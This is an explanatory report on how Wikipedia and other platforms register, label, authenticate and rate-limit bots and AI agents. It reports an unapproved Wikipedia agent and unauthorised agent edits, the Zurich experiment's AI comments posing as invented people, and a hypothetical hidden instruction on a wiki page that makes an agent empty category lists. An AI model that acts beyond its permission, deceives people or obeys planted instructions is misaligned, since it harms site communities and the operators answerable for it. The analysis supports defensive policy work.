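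Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of Covexent, later confirmed that he ran the agent and said he might have suggested that it write about the episode, according to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text* (2026). Malwarebytes reports that he had told it to edit whatever interested it. The agent's public code history also contained evidence that he had changed the program between the two uses of the stopping string. The indignant posts are weak evidence of what an agent does when left alone, because a person was adjusting this one and may have prompted the posts.

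Some editors doubted that an agent was involved. One of them replied that this hardly mattered, because the site would have to respond the same way to a person pretending to be an agent. That is correct for a block, but whether an agent is involved would matter more for an approval, because the group needs to know what it is approving.

| What the policy asks for | ClueBot NG | TomWikiAssist |
|---|---|---|
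| A name that shows automation | Yes | Not clearly. "Assist" could describe a person. |
| An identified operator | Two operators' accounts, on the bot's page | Nobody, until the agent volunteered a name |
| An exact task | Undoing edits that score above a threshold | Editing topics that it chose itself |
| A supervised trial | Yes, on live articles | None |
| A person to answer complaints | Yes, though the operators did not answer every error report | The agent answered |
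| A way to stop it without a block | A public page that administrators can edit | A string that worked once |

### The ban on AI-written text, and what it leaves open

TomWikiAssist arrived while editors were reconsidering their rules on AI. The guideline in force prohibited using a large language model (the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT and Claude) to write a new article from scratch, but it did not cover additions to existing articles. On 20 March 2026 editors replaced it with a guideline against using these models to generate or rewrite any article content. The editor Chaotic Enby proposed the new guideline with help from a group of volunteers who clean up AI-written text. Chaotic Enby told 404 Media that "holdouts of cautious optimism" were "turning to genuine worry", according to *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues,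 2026), a column in Wikipedia's own newspaper.

Reports of the vote differ. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* and Maiberg's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* give 40 to 2, while other reports give 44 to 2. Adair's (2026) *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* mentions a discussion among more than 40 editors, which fits either count. The difference matters little because support was overwhelming on either count, and Wikipedia's editors are supposed to settle discussions by weighing arguments rather than counting votes.

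The guideline has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest small improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they know that language well enough to check the result. Both depend on a person reading the text before saving it, so an agent working alone can't use either.

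Under the guideline, reviewers also shouldn't act on a suspicious writing style alone, because some people naturally write like a language model. They should look at the contributor's record and whether the text meets the site's content rules. This protects innocent editors, but it also helps undisclosed agents that write accurate articles.

The guideline regulates text, whoever submits it. It does not stop an agent from repairing links, changing categories or undoing other people's edits, because none of these adds AI-written prose to an article. Only the bot policy covers that work. In a discussion that began in February 2026, some editors argued that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already applied to agents. Others objected that the rule was written for fast, high-volume editing, and that an agent can work at a human pace. The objection is fair for that rule, but the policy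 defines a bot by whether a person makes the decisions, so a slow agent still needs approval.

English Wikipedia's editors do not appear to have adopted a separate rule for agents since then. Later in March, they blocked a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, under existing rules. Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, told AFP in June that AI would not be allowed to edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough" (*Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*). He does not make the site's rules, but his view matches the editors' practice. He did think agents could help by alerting editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

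Wales's suggestion is probably the most realistic option for an operator who wants to follow the rules. An agent could leave its findings on a page that belongs to its operator, where the policy allows automated edits without approval if they aren't disruptive. A human editor could then check the sources and write the article text. An operator who wanted the agent to edit articles itself would have to choose a task that involves no writing, propose an error rate, persuade other editors to accept it and then read through the trial edits. OpenAI's agents went through none of this before making the unauthorised edits to Wikimedia's wikis reported in October in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026).

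## How other platforms register and label bots

Most platforms ask much less of a bot's operator than Wikipedia does. Some only offer a box to tick. Others require the operator to register the bot, or they verify the operator's identity once the bot has spread. Of the eight platforms compared here, only OpenStreetMap expects a public discussion before the bot runs.

### Labels that operators apply themselves

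Mastodon is a social network made up of thousands of separately run servers. A bot's operator can tick a box marked "This is an automated account", which puts a label on the profile. Fedi.Tips' *Why are some accounts marked “Automated” on Mastodon?*, an unofficial guide, calls this good manners for any account that no person monitors. Nobody verifies the labels, and each server decides how to handle unlabeled bots.

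The social network Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, a technical standard that other apps can also use. The protocol's documentation includes a "bot" label that accounts can set on themselves. Independent moderation services can also label other people's accounts, so readers can choose a service they trust instead of relying on bot operators to be honest.

On Bluesky, a label doesn't exempt a bot from the spam rules. Bluesky's developer guidelines count automated interactions that notify a user, such as replies, as spam. Read literally, this forbids even a labelled bot from answering questions, although Bluesky's starter guide for bot makers allows replies to people who have tagged the bot. According to the pseudonymous blog astral100, Bluesky suspended a labelled bot called Amebo on its first day of answering questions at a 2026 conference, gave no explanation and later restored it. The blog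 argues that honest labels make bots easier for moderators to punish. One unexplained suspension is weak evidence for that, but it could discourage other operators from labelling their bots.

X's *Developer Agreement* requires a bot's operator to turn on the "Automated" label, state in the bot's profile who runs it, and link the bot to an account that a person manages. However, X's *About automated account labels* still describes the label as a feature for accounts invited to a test group.

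Most bots can post on X without prior review, but X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, require AI bots to get X's written approval before replying to people. An approved bot may reply only to someone who has shown that they want a response, and only once per interaction. The rules don't give criteria for approval.

X permits automation only through its API (the interface it provides for programs) and may permanently suspend accounts that use scripts to operate the website, so an agent that works through a web browser can't comply with its rules. If an agent uses the API to post from its user's account, the developer must describe the types of automated action to the user, get express consent, and ask again if the app's purpose changes substantially. A scheduling app can do this easily, but an agent that chooses its own steps would need a fixed list of permitted actions or would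 have to keep asking for consent.

### Registration on Telegram, GitHub and Reddit

On Telegram, a messaging app, an operator registers a bot by exchanging a few messages with BotFather, which is itself a bot. The new bot gets a username that normally ends in "bot" and a secret token for logging in. Nobody reviews its purpose, but Telegram's software prevents it from messaging anyone who hasn't contacted it first. X has a similar rule but relies on operators to obey it. An operator can still reach strangers on Telegram by automating an ordinary account.

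GitHub, where programmers share code, lets bots act through either a machine account or a GitHub App. A machine account is an ordinary account used only for automated tasks. A person has to open it, accept the terms and take responsibility for what it does, and other users may not be able to tell it from a human's account. A GitHub App has the word "bot" beside its name and can do only what each project's owner allowed when installing it. An owner could, for instance, let an agent comment on bug reports without letting it change the code.

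Reddit tightened its rules several times in 2026. Since 31 March, accounts that use automation in permitted ways have carried an App label on their profiles, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. Reddit labels both registered accounts and those it has identified as automated, so the label doesn't depend entirely on operators coming forward. Reddit may ask an account that behaves like a program to confirm that a person is behind it, and may restrict the account if it fails. Reddit is considering methods that include passkeys (login credentials stored on a phone or computer) and biometric checks by outside companies, which would not tell Reddit the person's name. Such a check shows that a person was present at that moment, but an agent's user could pass it and then hand the account back to the agent.

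Reddit is also closing the API that outside bots use, according to *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026). It stopped taking new requests for public access on 31 October 2026. On 12 January 2027 it will start cutting off apps that have neither registered nor answered its messages, and in March it will end public access for everyone except partners with written agreements. About 14,000 apps had registered by early October.

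Most of the surviving bots will have to move to Reddit's Developer Platform. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Reddit has set aside $1 million to help developers move them. This gives Reddit much more control than a register would, but volunteers who wrote their own moderation bots have to rebuild them. Reddit also benefits commercially, since companies that want its data will need an agreement. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, gave three reasons for the wider clampdown: a better experience for users, a stronger advertising business and less scraping. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, found two believable.

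### Discord's checks on growing bots

Discord hosts chat communities called servers. A small bot can run there without review, but under Discord's *Getting Your App Verified* it can't join more than 100 servers until the owner of its development team proves their identity. The owner sends an identity document to Stripe, a payments company that also verifies identities, and may have to repeat the check later. Discord says in its help pages that only a small number of security and legal staff can see the information. Users see a mark showing that the bot is verified, but not the owner's name.

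The person Discord verifies does not have to be the one who wrote the bot. Discord's *Bot Verification FAQ for Parents Legal Guardians and Other Sponsors* tells young developers to transfer ownership of the team to an adult, who then submits the document. This check gives Discord an adult who can answer for the bot, but little information about how the bot behaves.

A separate review covers sensitive data, such as the text of people's messages. Its threshold used to be 100 servers as well. Under that rule, a bot in 90 servers with 5,000 members each could read messages from up to 450,000 people without review, while one in 150 groups of 20 friends had to apply. Discord's *A Note to App Developers* announced that the review would instead depend on the number of users a bot can reach, with a threshold of 10,000. Approved bots would also face an annual review, because a bot may serve a very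 different purpose a year after it gained access. That reason applies even more to an agent, whose purpose can change whenever somebody rewrites its instructions.

### OpenStreetMap's public discussion

OpenStreetMap is a world map that volunteers edit. Its *Automated Edits code of conduct* requires anyone who wants to change map data without reviewing each object to publish a plan and discuss it with the community. The plan should describe in detail the algorithm that will choose the changes and give a way to contact the operator, preferably with a real name. The code also applies to people who use find-and-replace. OpenStreetMap has no equivalent of Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group.

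Operators can fix obvious typos, such as "coulvert" for "culvert", without discussion. They should take more care with a playground tagged "swingy", because the mapper may have meant either a swing or a springy toy. They can't get general permission to fix misspelled tags. Operators must test a few edits first, mark every batch as automated and leave alone the work of any mapper who opts out.

No one formally approves a plan, so an operator can't easily tell when the discussion is over. In a 2016 mailing-list exchange, Matthijs Melissen complained that the need for consensus made the code nearly impossible to follow. Ramm (2016), in *Automated edits code of conduct*, replied with the wording of the 2014 version. Under that version, a plan needed no formal vote, but operators were to change or drop it if it met significant objection, even from a minority. The current code suggests leaving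 dissenters' edits or areas out of the plan.

OpenStreetMap's *Automated edits* warns that other mappers may undo undiscussed changes without discussion. Moderators can be gentler. Clifford Snow of the Data Working Group, which handles disputes, once left a user's edits in place and imposed a zero-hour block, which ended as soon as the user had read his message. In the message he listed the user's duties, including waiting, typically for two weeks, for comments.

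An AI agent's operator would struggle to write such a plan, just as they would with a Wikipedia bot request. The code offers an alternative that suits agents better. They can send suspected errors to a quality-checking tool, where a person with local knowledge can decide.

### The eight sets of rules compared

| Platform | What triggers the duty | What somebody checks | Who sees the result | Sanction |
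|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastodon | Running an account that no person monitors | Nothing | Anyone who opens the profile | Depends on the server |
| Bluesky | No firm trigger, since the label is available but apparently optional | Nothing | Anyone whose app displays the label | Suspension for spam, with or without a label |
| X | Automating an account | Nothing for most bots, but X reviews AI reply bots | Everyone sees the label and the managing account | Lower visibility or suspension, possibly permanent for scripting the website |
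| Telegram | Using the interface for bots | Nothing about the bot's purpose | Everyone, from the username | Telegram can remove the bot |
| GitHub | Opening a machine account or registering an App | Project owners review an App's permissions | Everyone sees an App's label, but machine accounts have none | Suspension, or removal from a project |
| Reddit | Automating an account or using the API | Whether a person is behind a suspected bot | Everyone sees the App label | Restrictions, loss of API access or a ban |
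| Discord | Passing 100 servers, or reaching 10,000 users with access to sensitive data | The owner's identity, and the use of sensitive data | Users see that the bot is verified, and only a few staff can see whose identity it was | The bot can't grow, or loses the data |
| OpenStreetMap | Changing map data without reviewing each object | The community discusses the method | Everyone, from the plan and the marked edits | Reversal, a warning or a block |

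### Whether platforms catch undeclared bots

*Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of eight social platforms by a team based at the University of Notre Dame. The researchers opened accounts by hand, then used a script that controlled a web browser to log in and post material from OpenAI's models. Most posts consisted of the word "test". The researchers looked for signs of enforcement from 10 June to 31 July 2024.

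The script eventually posted on all eight platforms, and none of them flagged or removed the posts. X and LinkedIn took no action, although both prohibited this kind of automation. Meta suspended the first three accounts on both Facebook and Instagram, but not the fourth on either. The researchers suspect that frequent logins led Meta to detect the earlier accounts. If so, an operator who logged in less often might have avoided suspension.

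The results for the other platforms are weaker evidence. On Reddit, the bot posted only in a private community the researchers had created, so it broke no rule. On Mastodon, it ignored a code of conduct that requires bots to identify themselves, but the code that Radivojevic and colleagues cite appears to belong to a different server from the one they used. For ethical reasons, the bots never replied to anyone, so the study shows that a bot that doesn't reply could get onto these platforms. It didn't test how long a bot that argues with strangers would last.

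Reddit has since reported removing around 100,000 accounts a day, according to Help Net Security. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, writes that Reddit's updated AI systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. People still see spam more than 23 million times a day, or roughly once for every six of Reddit's daily visitors. These figures include spam from people as well as bots, but not spam that Reddit fails to recognise.

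### The University of Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran a much harsher test of enforcement, although they were studying persuasion. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Its rules forbid undisclosed bots and AI-generated content.

The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by AI models. Some were written under invented identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the reader's age, gender and politics from past posts so that the argument could target that person. Its instructions falsely stated that the users had consented.

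Members of the community award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, doubted that the comparison was fair, because human or AI debaters who are allowed to invent personal stories could outperform truthful ones.

A researcher had read every comment before it was posted to check for harm. That review might have exempted the comments under AB 410, the failed California bill, but it did not inform readers that they were arguing with a program.

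The researchers informed the moderators only after the experiment ended. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and said they would have refused permission. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and announced formal legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The university's ethics committee had earlier advised the team to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

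Lee said that Reddit had detected many of the fake accounts, but others had carried on for months. Every sanction except the bans depended on knowing who was responsible, which the moderators learned from the researchers. A marketing firm that did not disclose its fake accounts would have risked little more than losing some free accounts.

### Features that depend on controlling accounts

X can put a label under a bot's name because X controls how profiles appear. Discord can stop a bot at 100 servers because bots can join servers only through Discord. The owner of an ordinary website often has no profile to label, because many visitors read its pages without an account. The owner also can't count how many other sites an agent uses, and can block the agent only from their own site.

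Reddit could not apply registration to software that reads without logging in. Its RSS feeds let programs collect a community's newest posts without an account. Reddit blamed the feeds for large-scale scraping and stopped supporting them on 13 November 2026. Moderators can get alerts another way, but Reddit wrote in an announcement quoted by Rijo that there is "no replacement" for other uses. A small site could copy Reddit only by making everyone log in, which would drive away some human readers.

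OpenStreetMap's documentation rules are easier to copy. A forum or wiki can require each agent to link its posts to a public page that names a contact, describes the task and explains how to opt out, but the page doesn't prove who the operator is. Labels on the AT Protocol can follow an account from one app to another.

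## Verifying an agent's identity by technical means

A site that asks agents to identify themselves also needs a way to detect impersonators. The oldest methods rely on agents to be honest. Stronger methods check which network a request came from, and since 2025 some companies have had their agents sign requests cryptographically.

### User-agent strings and robots.txt

A program that requests a web page normally sends a user-agent string, such as "ChatGPT-User" for the tool that fetches pages for ChatGPT. The program's author chooses the string and can change it in one line of code.

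Site owners use these names in robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages each bot should avoid. The wiki where Ines Moller runs Shelfmark, the invented agent that tidies categories, could list its discussion pages as off limits to "Shelfmark". This works only if Shelfmark reads the file, obeys it and uses its own name. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that robots.txt is advisory and that many bots ignore it.

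Petrillo and Müller report in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that some crawlers visiting sites run by the foundation that hosts Wikipedia follow links that robots.txt excludes, and others use false names. Anyone can pretend to be "AIbot", so a limit on that name may also affect people who did nothing wrong.

H.R. 9915, the pending US bill on stealth bots, would make it riskier for an agent to give a false name, but a site owner would still see only a line of text and couldn't tell whether the name was true.

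### Network addresses

A request also arrives from a network address, which is harder to fake because the site sends its reply there. Several AI companies publish the address ranges their bots use, so a site can check whether a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User comes from one of OpenAI's. The site can also do a reverse lookup, which finds the name listed for the address in the internet's name system. Whoever controls an address can give it a misleading name, so the site then checks that the name leads back to the same address.

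Impostors seem to account for little of the traffic under well-known bot names, at least on the few sites researchers have examined. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) counted a visit as a possible fake if it came from a network that the bot hardly ever used. By that rule, 33 of 9,103 Googlebot visits were possible fakes, as were 381 of 15,132 visits from Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu. The institution that ran the sites may already have filtered out many impostors, so rates elsewhere could be higher.

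Address checks also raise false alarms. In the logs of a single website, *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More* (2026) found that the network provider had failed to verify 50.6% of requests under the name ChatGPT-User. But only 1% of ChatGPT-User requests were both unverified and from outside the networks associated with OpenAI. Most of the other unverified requests were probably duplicate log entries for genuine fetches. The provider never verified a request under the name Perplexity-User, and almost all of those requests came from unlisted networks. They could have come from Perplexity's own agents on other servers or from strangers using its name, and it was impossible to tell which from the logs.

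Many sites already refuse visitors based on the name they give. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested the same pages from the 10,000 most popular sites, changing only the name in the user-agent string. About 21% of the sites refused ChatGPT-User, compared with 0.5% for a Firefox browser and 5.7% for an unknown bot. The researchers also requested 326 pages with a genuine Claude tool, which connects from one of Anthropic's published addresses. It received 77% of the pages that sites had refused when the researchers imitated it.

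Sites could not tell that imitation from an impostor, so many of the refusals were arguably correct. But the results give honest operators a reason to stop declaring their agents, because a bot posing as Firefox can access almost every site.

Even a successful address check identifies a company, not an agent. ChatGPT's requests for a student and for a spammer can come from the same address range. The method also works badly for people like Moller, who have no addresses of their own. Nottingham (2026) points out in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* that a bot on rented servers loses its reputation whenever its address changes. It can also end up on a block list because of something another tenant did from the same address.

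### How Web Bot Auth signs a request

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a stronger method called Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. The operator publishes a key, the agent signs its requests, and the site checks each signature against the key. Neither side has to contact the other beforehand.

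Moller first has her software generate a key pair. Shelfmark signs with the private key, which stays secret. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it. Moller then puts the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed location on a website she controls, here moller.example.

At 09:00 Shelfmark asks the wiki for its page about a poet, Rosa Petrie. The request contains these parts:

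| Part | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Method and page | Read "Rosa Petrie" | Asks for one page |
| Site | The wiki's domain name | Ties the signature to this wiki |
| Location of the keys | moller.example | Shows the wiki where to find the public key |
| Created, expires | 09:00:00, 09:01:00 | Limits how long the signature works |
| Key ID | A short code computed from the public key | Picks out the right key in the directory |
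| Tag | web-bot-auth | Marks what the signature is for |
| Signature | A code that only the private key can produce | Lets the wiki check all the rows above |

Changing any of the first six rows invalidates the signature. The draft requires fewer signed fields than this, because an agent may sign the site's name and leave out the method and page.

The wiki then makes its check:

1. It fetches the directory from moller.example, or uses a copy that it saved recently.
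2. It finds the key whose ID matches the one in the request.
3. It reassembles the signed parts from the request as it arrived, and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits them.
4. It checks that the signature has not expired.

If everything matches, somebody with a key published at moller.example signed the request. The wiki can then log, limit or block moller.example by name. Moller can replace her keys without losing her standing, because the wiki ties that standing to the directory's location, not to a particular key. If the directory is offline and the wiki has no saved copy, the request counts as "unverified", not "invalid". Meunier and Major advise sites to treat an unverified request as one clue about a visitor, not as evidence of fraud.

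If Moller wants separate identities for two copies of Shelfmark, she has to give each copy its own key and its own directory.

### Copied signatures and stolen keys

If an impostor obtains a signed request, perhaps from a leaked log or from a proxy (a server that passes traffic along), what he can do with it depends on what Shelfmark signed.

| What the impostor sends | Signature leaves out the method and page | Signature covers the method and page |
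|---|---|---|
| His own request, naming moller.example but signed with his own key | Fails, because her directory doesn't list his key | Fails |
| The copied request, to a different wiki | Fails, because the site's name has changed | Fails |
| The copied signature, with a request for another page on the same wiki | Works until it expires | Fails |
| The copied signature, with an edit instead of a request to read | Works until it expires | Fails |
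| An exact copy, to the same wiki | Works until it expires | Works until it expires |

An agent that submits edits also needs to sign a digest, a short code computed from the text of the edit. Otherwise the signature does not cover that text, and someone who copied a signed edit could resend it with different words.

The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. One minute is much safer for Shelfmark, although signatures that expire very quickly can fail when two computers' clocks disagree. A site can also stop exact copies by asking for a number that the agent uses only once and refusing any number it has already seen. The draft leaves this to each site, and a site with many servers would need a shared record of used numbers.

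Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything as Moller. Moller can remove the key from her directory, but sites will keep accepting it until they refresh their saved copies of the directory. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for 24 hours, and the draft defines no faster way to cancel a key.

An impostor can also fool a careless site without stealing anything. He publishes his own key in his own directory and visits the site once, so the site saves the key. Then he signs a second request with the same key but names moller.example as its directory. If the site looks up keys without checking which directory each came from, it will accept the request as Moller's. Moller can't prevent this because the site never consults her directory. The draft therefore requires sites to look up the directory and the key as a pair.

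### Who signs and who checks

The IETF's working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, but Meunier and Major had not yet sent it to the steering group that approves standards. The working group is behind schedule, as the finished specification was due in April, according to its charter page, IETF's *Web Bot Auth*.

Companies have started using signatures anyway. The *Web Bot Auth directory* from Lumar, a software vendor, reports that OpenAI signs its agents' requests and that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs by default. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures for the websites they serve. CHEQ, a security vendor, reports that Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs requests, and that Google began signing in June. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues had found only ChatGPT Agent signing its requests, so the practice has spread, at least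 among large firms.

No one seems to have published a figure for the share of bot requests that carry a signature. Lumar calls signing niche on the open web, which is probably fair, since vendors have more reason to exaggerate adoption than to understate it.

A valid signature doesn't guarantee an agent access. According to Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic*, the company classifies a request with a valid signature as a validated bot, and its customer then chooses whether to allow, challenge, delay or block it.

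### What a valid signature leaves open

Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. If the agents that traded test answers on the German wiki had signed every post, researchers would have identified the company sooner, but the posts would have been the same. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon one directory and set up another. The draft does not try to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

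Signing also depends on the software around the model. An agent that finds another route to the internet, such as a script it writes itself, may send unsigned requests. Meunier and Major warn sites not to draw conclusions from a missing signature, because most requests from both people and bots are unsigned.

A signature can't show that somebody has hijacked the agent. Suppose a vandal, without stealing anything or altering the model, hides a sentence on a wiki page telling AI agents to empty the list of categories. If Shelfmark obeys, its software signs the edit with the right key, and the wiki correctly attributes the damage to Shelfmark.

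The person behind the request may be several steps away. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent fetches a page through a remote browser run by another company. The agent signs the request, and the browser adds a second signature that covers the first. The site can then tell that the browser forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. The draft leaves delegation to other standards.

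Delegation through several agents is still unsolved. If Moller lets Shelfmark recategorise 400 pages and Shelfmark hands 50 of them to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's permission should cover only those 50. *AI Identity* states the general rule that each handover may narrow the permission but never widen it. It found that OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, handles one handover well, but that no deployed standard lets a site check a chain of several handovers.

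### Agent IDs and delegated credentials

Proposals for agent IDs would add information that a signature lacks. In the 2024 paper *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues proposed that an instance's identifier should help people learn whether the agent has a safety certificate, whom to investigate after an incident and whom to contact to shut it down. They thought IDs would be most worthwhile for agents that move money or contact real people.

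Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed design from a workshop that August. An operator would register an agent with a third party, which would record the person or company responsible and issue a pseudonymous identifier. Like a number plate, the identifier would mean little to a stranger, but the registry could trace it. The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, which would include:

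- the AI model, the evaluations it has been through and the company that provides the agent;
- the person or organisation for whom it acts;
- what it may do, and who approved that.

A forum might only check that an agent's identifier exists, while a bank could ask to see the agent's profile before letting it transfer a large sum. Hadfield and colleagues think that companies could start the scheme without new legislation, and they want it to track agents that split into versions or run as identical copies. The scheme would help victims of malicious operators only where banks, cloud companies and other gatekeepers refused unregistered agents.

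Part of this design is a delegated credential, which records what a person has allowed an agent to do and for how long. Someone who uses OAuth to let a calendar app read their email without giving it their password already uses a simple version. According to figures cited in *AI Identity*, though, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, and only 21.9% treat each agent as having its own identity. If six agents share one key, the logs can't show which of them deleted a file.

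Other researchers want to avoid a central registry. A decentralised identifier is a name that an agent's software creates from a public key, so the agent can prove the name is its own by signing a message. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who is the 'I' in AI* that these identifiers suit agents better than names from one issuer, because operators can copy and retire agents at machine speed on platforms with no common registrar. Their design links the identifier to the agent's model, a record of its usual behaviour, and a time-limited delegation from a person. Comparing the agent's behaviour with that record could expose an operator who registers one model and secretly runs another.

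Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, object that a key proves only that somebody holds it. They propose treating the agent's code as its identity. The owner unlocks the agent with a biometric check, and the agent then sends a mathematical proof that it is running the registered code, without revealing the code. This would catch an impostor who had stolen the key but ran a different program. It would probably not catch the vandal's hidden sentence, because Shelfmark would still be running its registered code when it obeyed the sentence.

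Standards bodies are at an earlier stage. A centre at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published a concept paper on agent identity, and NIST's AI centre began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. *AI Identity*, which reviewed the field that April, found no practical guidance for companies in the concept paper.

The OpenID Foundation maintains a standard that many websites use to let people log in with an account from another company. The foundation has proposed that agents act openly "on behalf of" a user, so that a site's records show an agent working for Moller and not Moller herself. The site would ask for her consent by sending a request to her own device. *AI Identity* objects that such requests cannot keep pace with autonomous agents. If Shelfmark asked Moller to approve 400 changes, she would probably stop reading the requests after the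 first dozen.

### Objections about gatekeeping, cost and anonymity

Nottingham reports a concern that a standard for authenticating bots could lead to a web where every bot has to authenticate. That would make it harder to launch new bots and would shift power towards large companies. Some people also see bots as a check on powerful sites, or worry about users who rely on accessibility tools and agents to read the web.

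The fear of gatekeepers has some basis. One of the draft's two authors works at Cloudflare, which already handles traffic for more than a fifth of websites. Chen and colleagues found that a few intermediaries were responsible for most refusals of AI agents. In 88% of the refusals of page-fetching agents, the site had not announced the restriction in robots.txt, so an operator who read that file would not have expected the refusal.

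Supporters reply that the protocol needs no gatekeeper, since Moller can create and publish keys without asking Cloudflare or anyone else. She would also gain more than Google, because her reputation would no longer depend on rented addresses, and buying her own block would be expensive. The working group's charter requires it to take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks".

This reply is right about the protocol, but it doesn't cover what happens after a site checks the signature. A valid signature from moller.example means little to a site that has never heard of her, and many sites will rely on their network company's list of trusted bots. The working group has promised a document on running the system and its effects on the openness of the web. It was due in August 2026, and the group's page lists no draft.

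Most small sites would also find it easier to let a large network company such as Cloudflare or Akamai check signatures. Checking takes computing power, and the site has to fetch directories that strangers have named. An attacker could point the site to an enormous file or to a private machine on the site's own network, so the owner needs to limit the size, time and destination of each fetch.

Operators have less work to do. They don't need their own domain, because the draft accepts a key file at any secure web address, including a page on somebody else's site. But they have to keep the file online. If it goes down, every site whose saved copy has expired will treat their agent as unverified.

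Pseudonymity is harder to preserve. Meunier and Major assume that agents want to be publicly identifiable, and suggest that agents that don't should use a different protocol. But they recommend that a key represent a role or a company rather than a person. Moller could sign as "shelfmark-bot" instead of under her surname, although the company that sold her the domain would probably still know who she was.

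Another IETF group considered a companion draft that would protect her better. Pauly (2026), a message asking whether to adopt the draft, says one of its options is for the agent to send a key with the request itself. A site could then recognise the same key on the next visit without learning a web address or a name. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) would go further by letting sites admit and limit bots without linking a request to a particular sender.

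Some credentials let the holder prove one fact without revealing the rest. Lin and colleagues describe how an issuer signs a set of claims about someone, who can later prove a single claim, such as being over 18, without showing a birth date. An encyclopedia could use the same technique to certify that it had approved Moller's agent for spelling corrections. Another wiki could then accept the agent without learning her name, but it would have to trust the encyclopedia's judgement. Issuers would therefore gain some control over which agents other sites accept.

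A personhood credential applies this idea to people. It would prove that its holder is a real person and has only one such credential from that issuer, without revealing who the person is. A forum could then allow anonymous members but limit each of them to one account. A member could still hand the account to an agent, as could happen with the checks Reddit is considering. But someone posing as 500 voters would need the credentials of 499 other people.

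These credentials let a victim learn the holder's name only if the issuer keeps a record of who holds each one. Hadfield and colleagues propose that a neutral third party keep such records and disclose them only through due process of law after an agent has caused harm. That would protect Moller from an annoyed editor, but it would protect a whistleblower less well, because a prosecutor might obtain the record or a hacker might steal it.

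## Setting rate limits

Once a site can recognise an agent, it can cap how much the agent does. A rate limit can protect the servers that answer requests or the people who check what bots write. A server can answer thousands of requests a minute, but a volunteer may need two minutes to check one edit against its source. Sites therefore usually need a much lower limit for writing than for reading.

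### Limits that protect servers

Bots can use a lot of a site's resources even when they only read its pages. Petrillo and Müller report that bots account for 35% of page views on Wikimedia's sites but 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. People mostly open popular pages, and Wikimedia stores copies of those close to readers. Crawlers also open obscure pages, which the main data centres have to supply.

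Some requests take more computing power to answer than others, and a limit that only counts requests doesn't reflect this difference. Crossref, which keeps records of scholarly publications, switched to limits that depend on the type of request. According to Crossref's *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026), the change affects a small number of users who send large volumes of complex requests from several network addresses.

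Wikimedia's newest limits depend mostly on whether visitors identify themselves. In March 2026 it could not identify the source of about a third of the requests to its APIs. Wikimedia's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) announced low caps for those requests and higher ones for the rest. Wikimedia has published these figures, though it was still adjusting some of the limits:

| Who sends the request | Cap |
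|---|---|
| A program known only by its network address | 500 requests an hour |
| A web browser that has not logged in | 1,000 requests an hour |
| A bot that has logged in | 10,000 requests an hour |
| An account with a community-approved bot right on any Wikimedia wiki | None |

An agent that looks up a few facts for one person will rarely reach the lowest cap, which allows one request every seven seconds. A company that wants pages in bulk can use Wikimedia Enterprise, a separate service that charges heavy users. Its *Enhanced Free API Accounts* offers 5,000 free on-demand requests a month.

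These limits encourage bots to identify themselves, because a bot that logs in gets twenty times the allowance of one that doesn't. On many other sites, identifying itself only makes an agent easier to refuse. But since a bot right on any wiki removes the cap on all of them, a bot can get the exemption through the wiki with the most lenient approval procedure.

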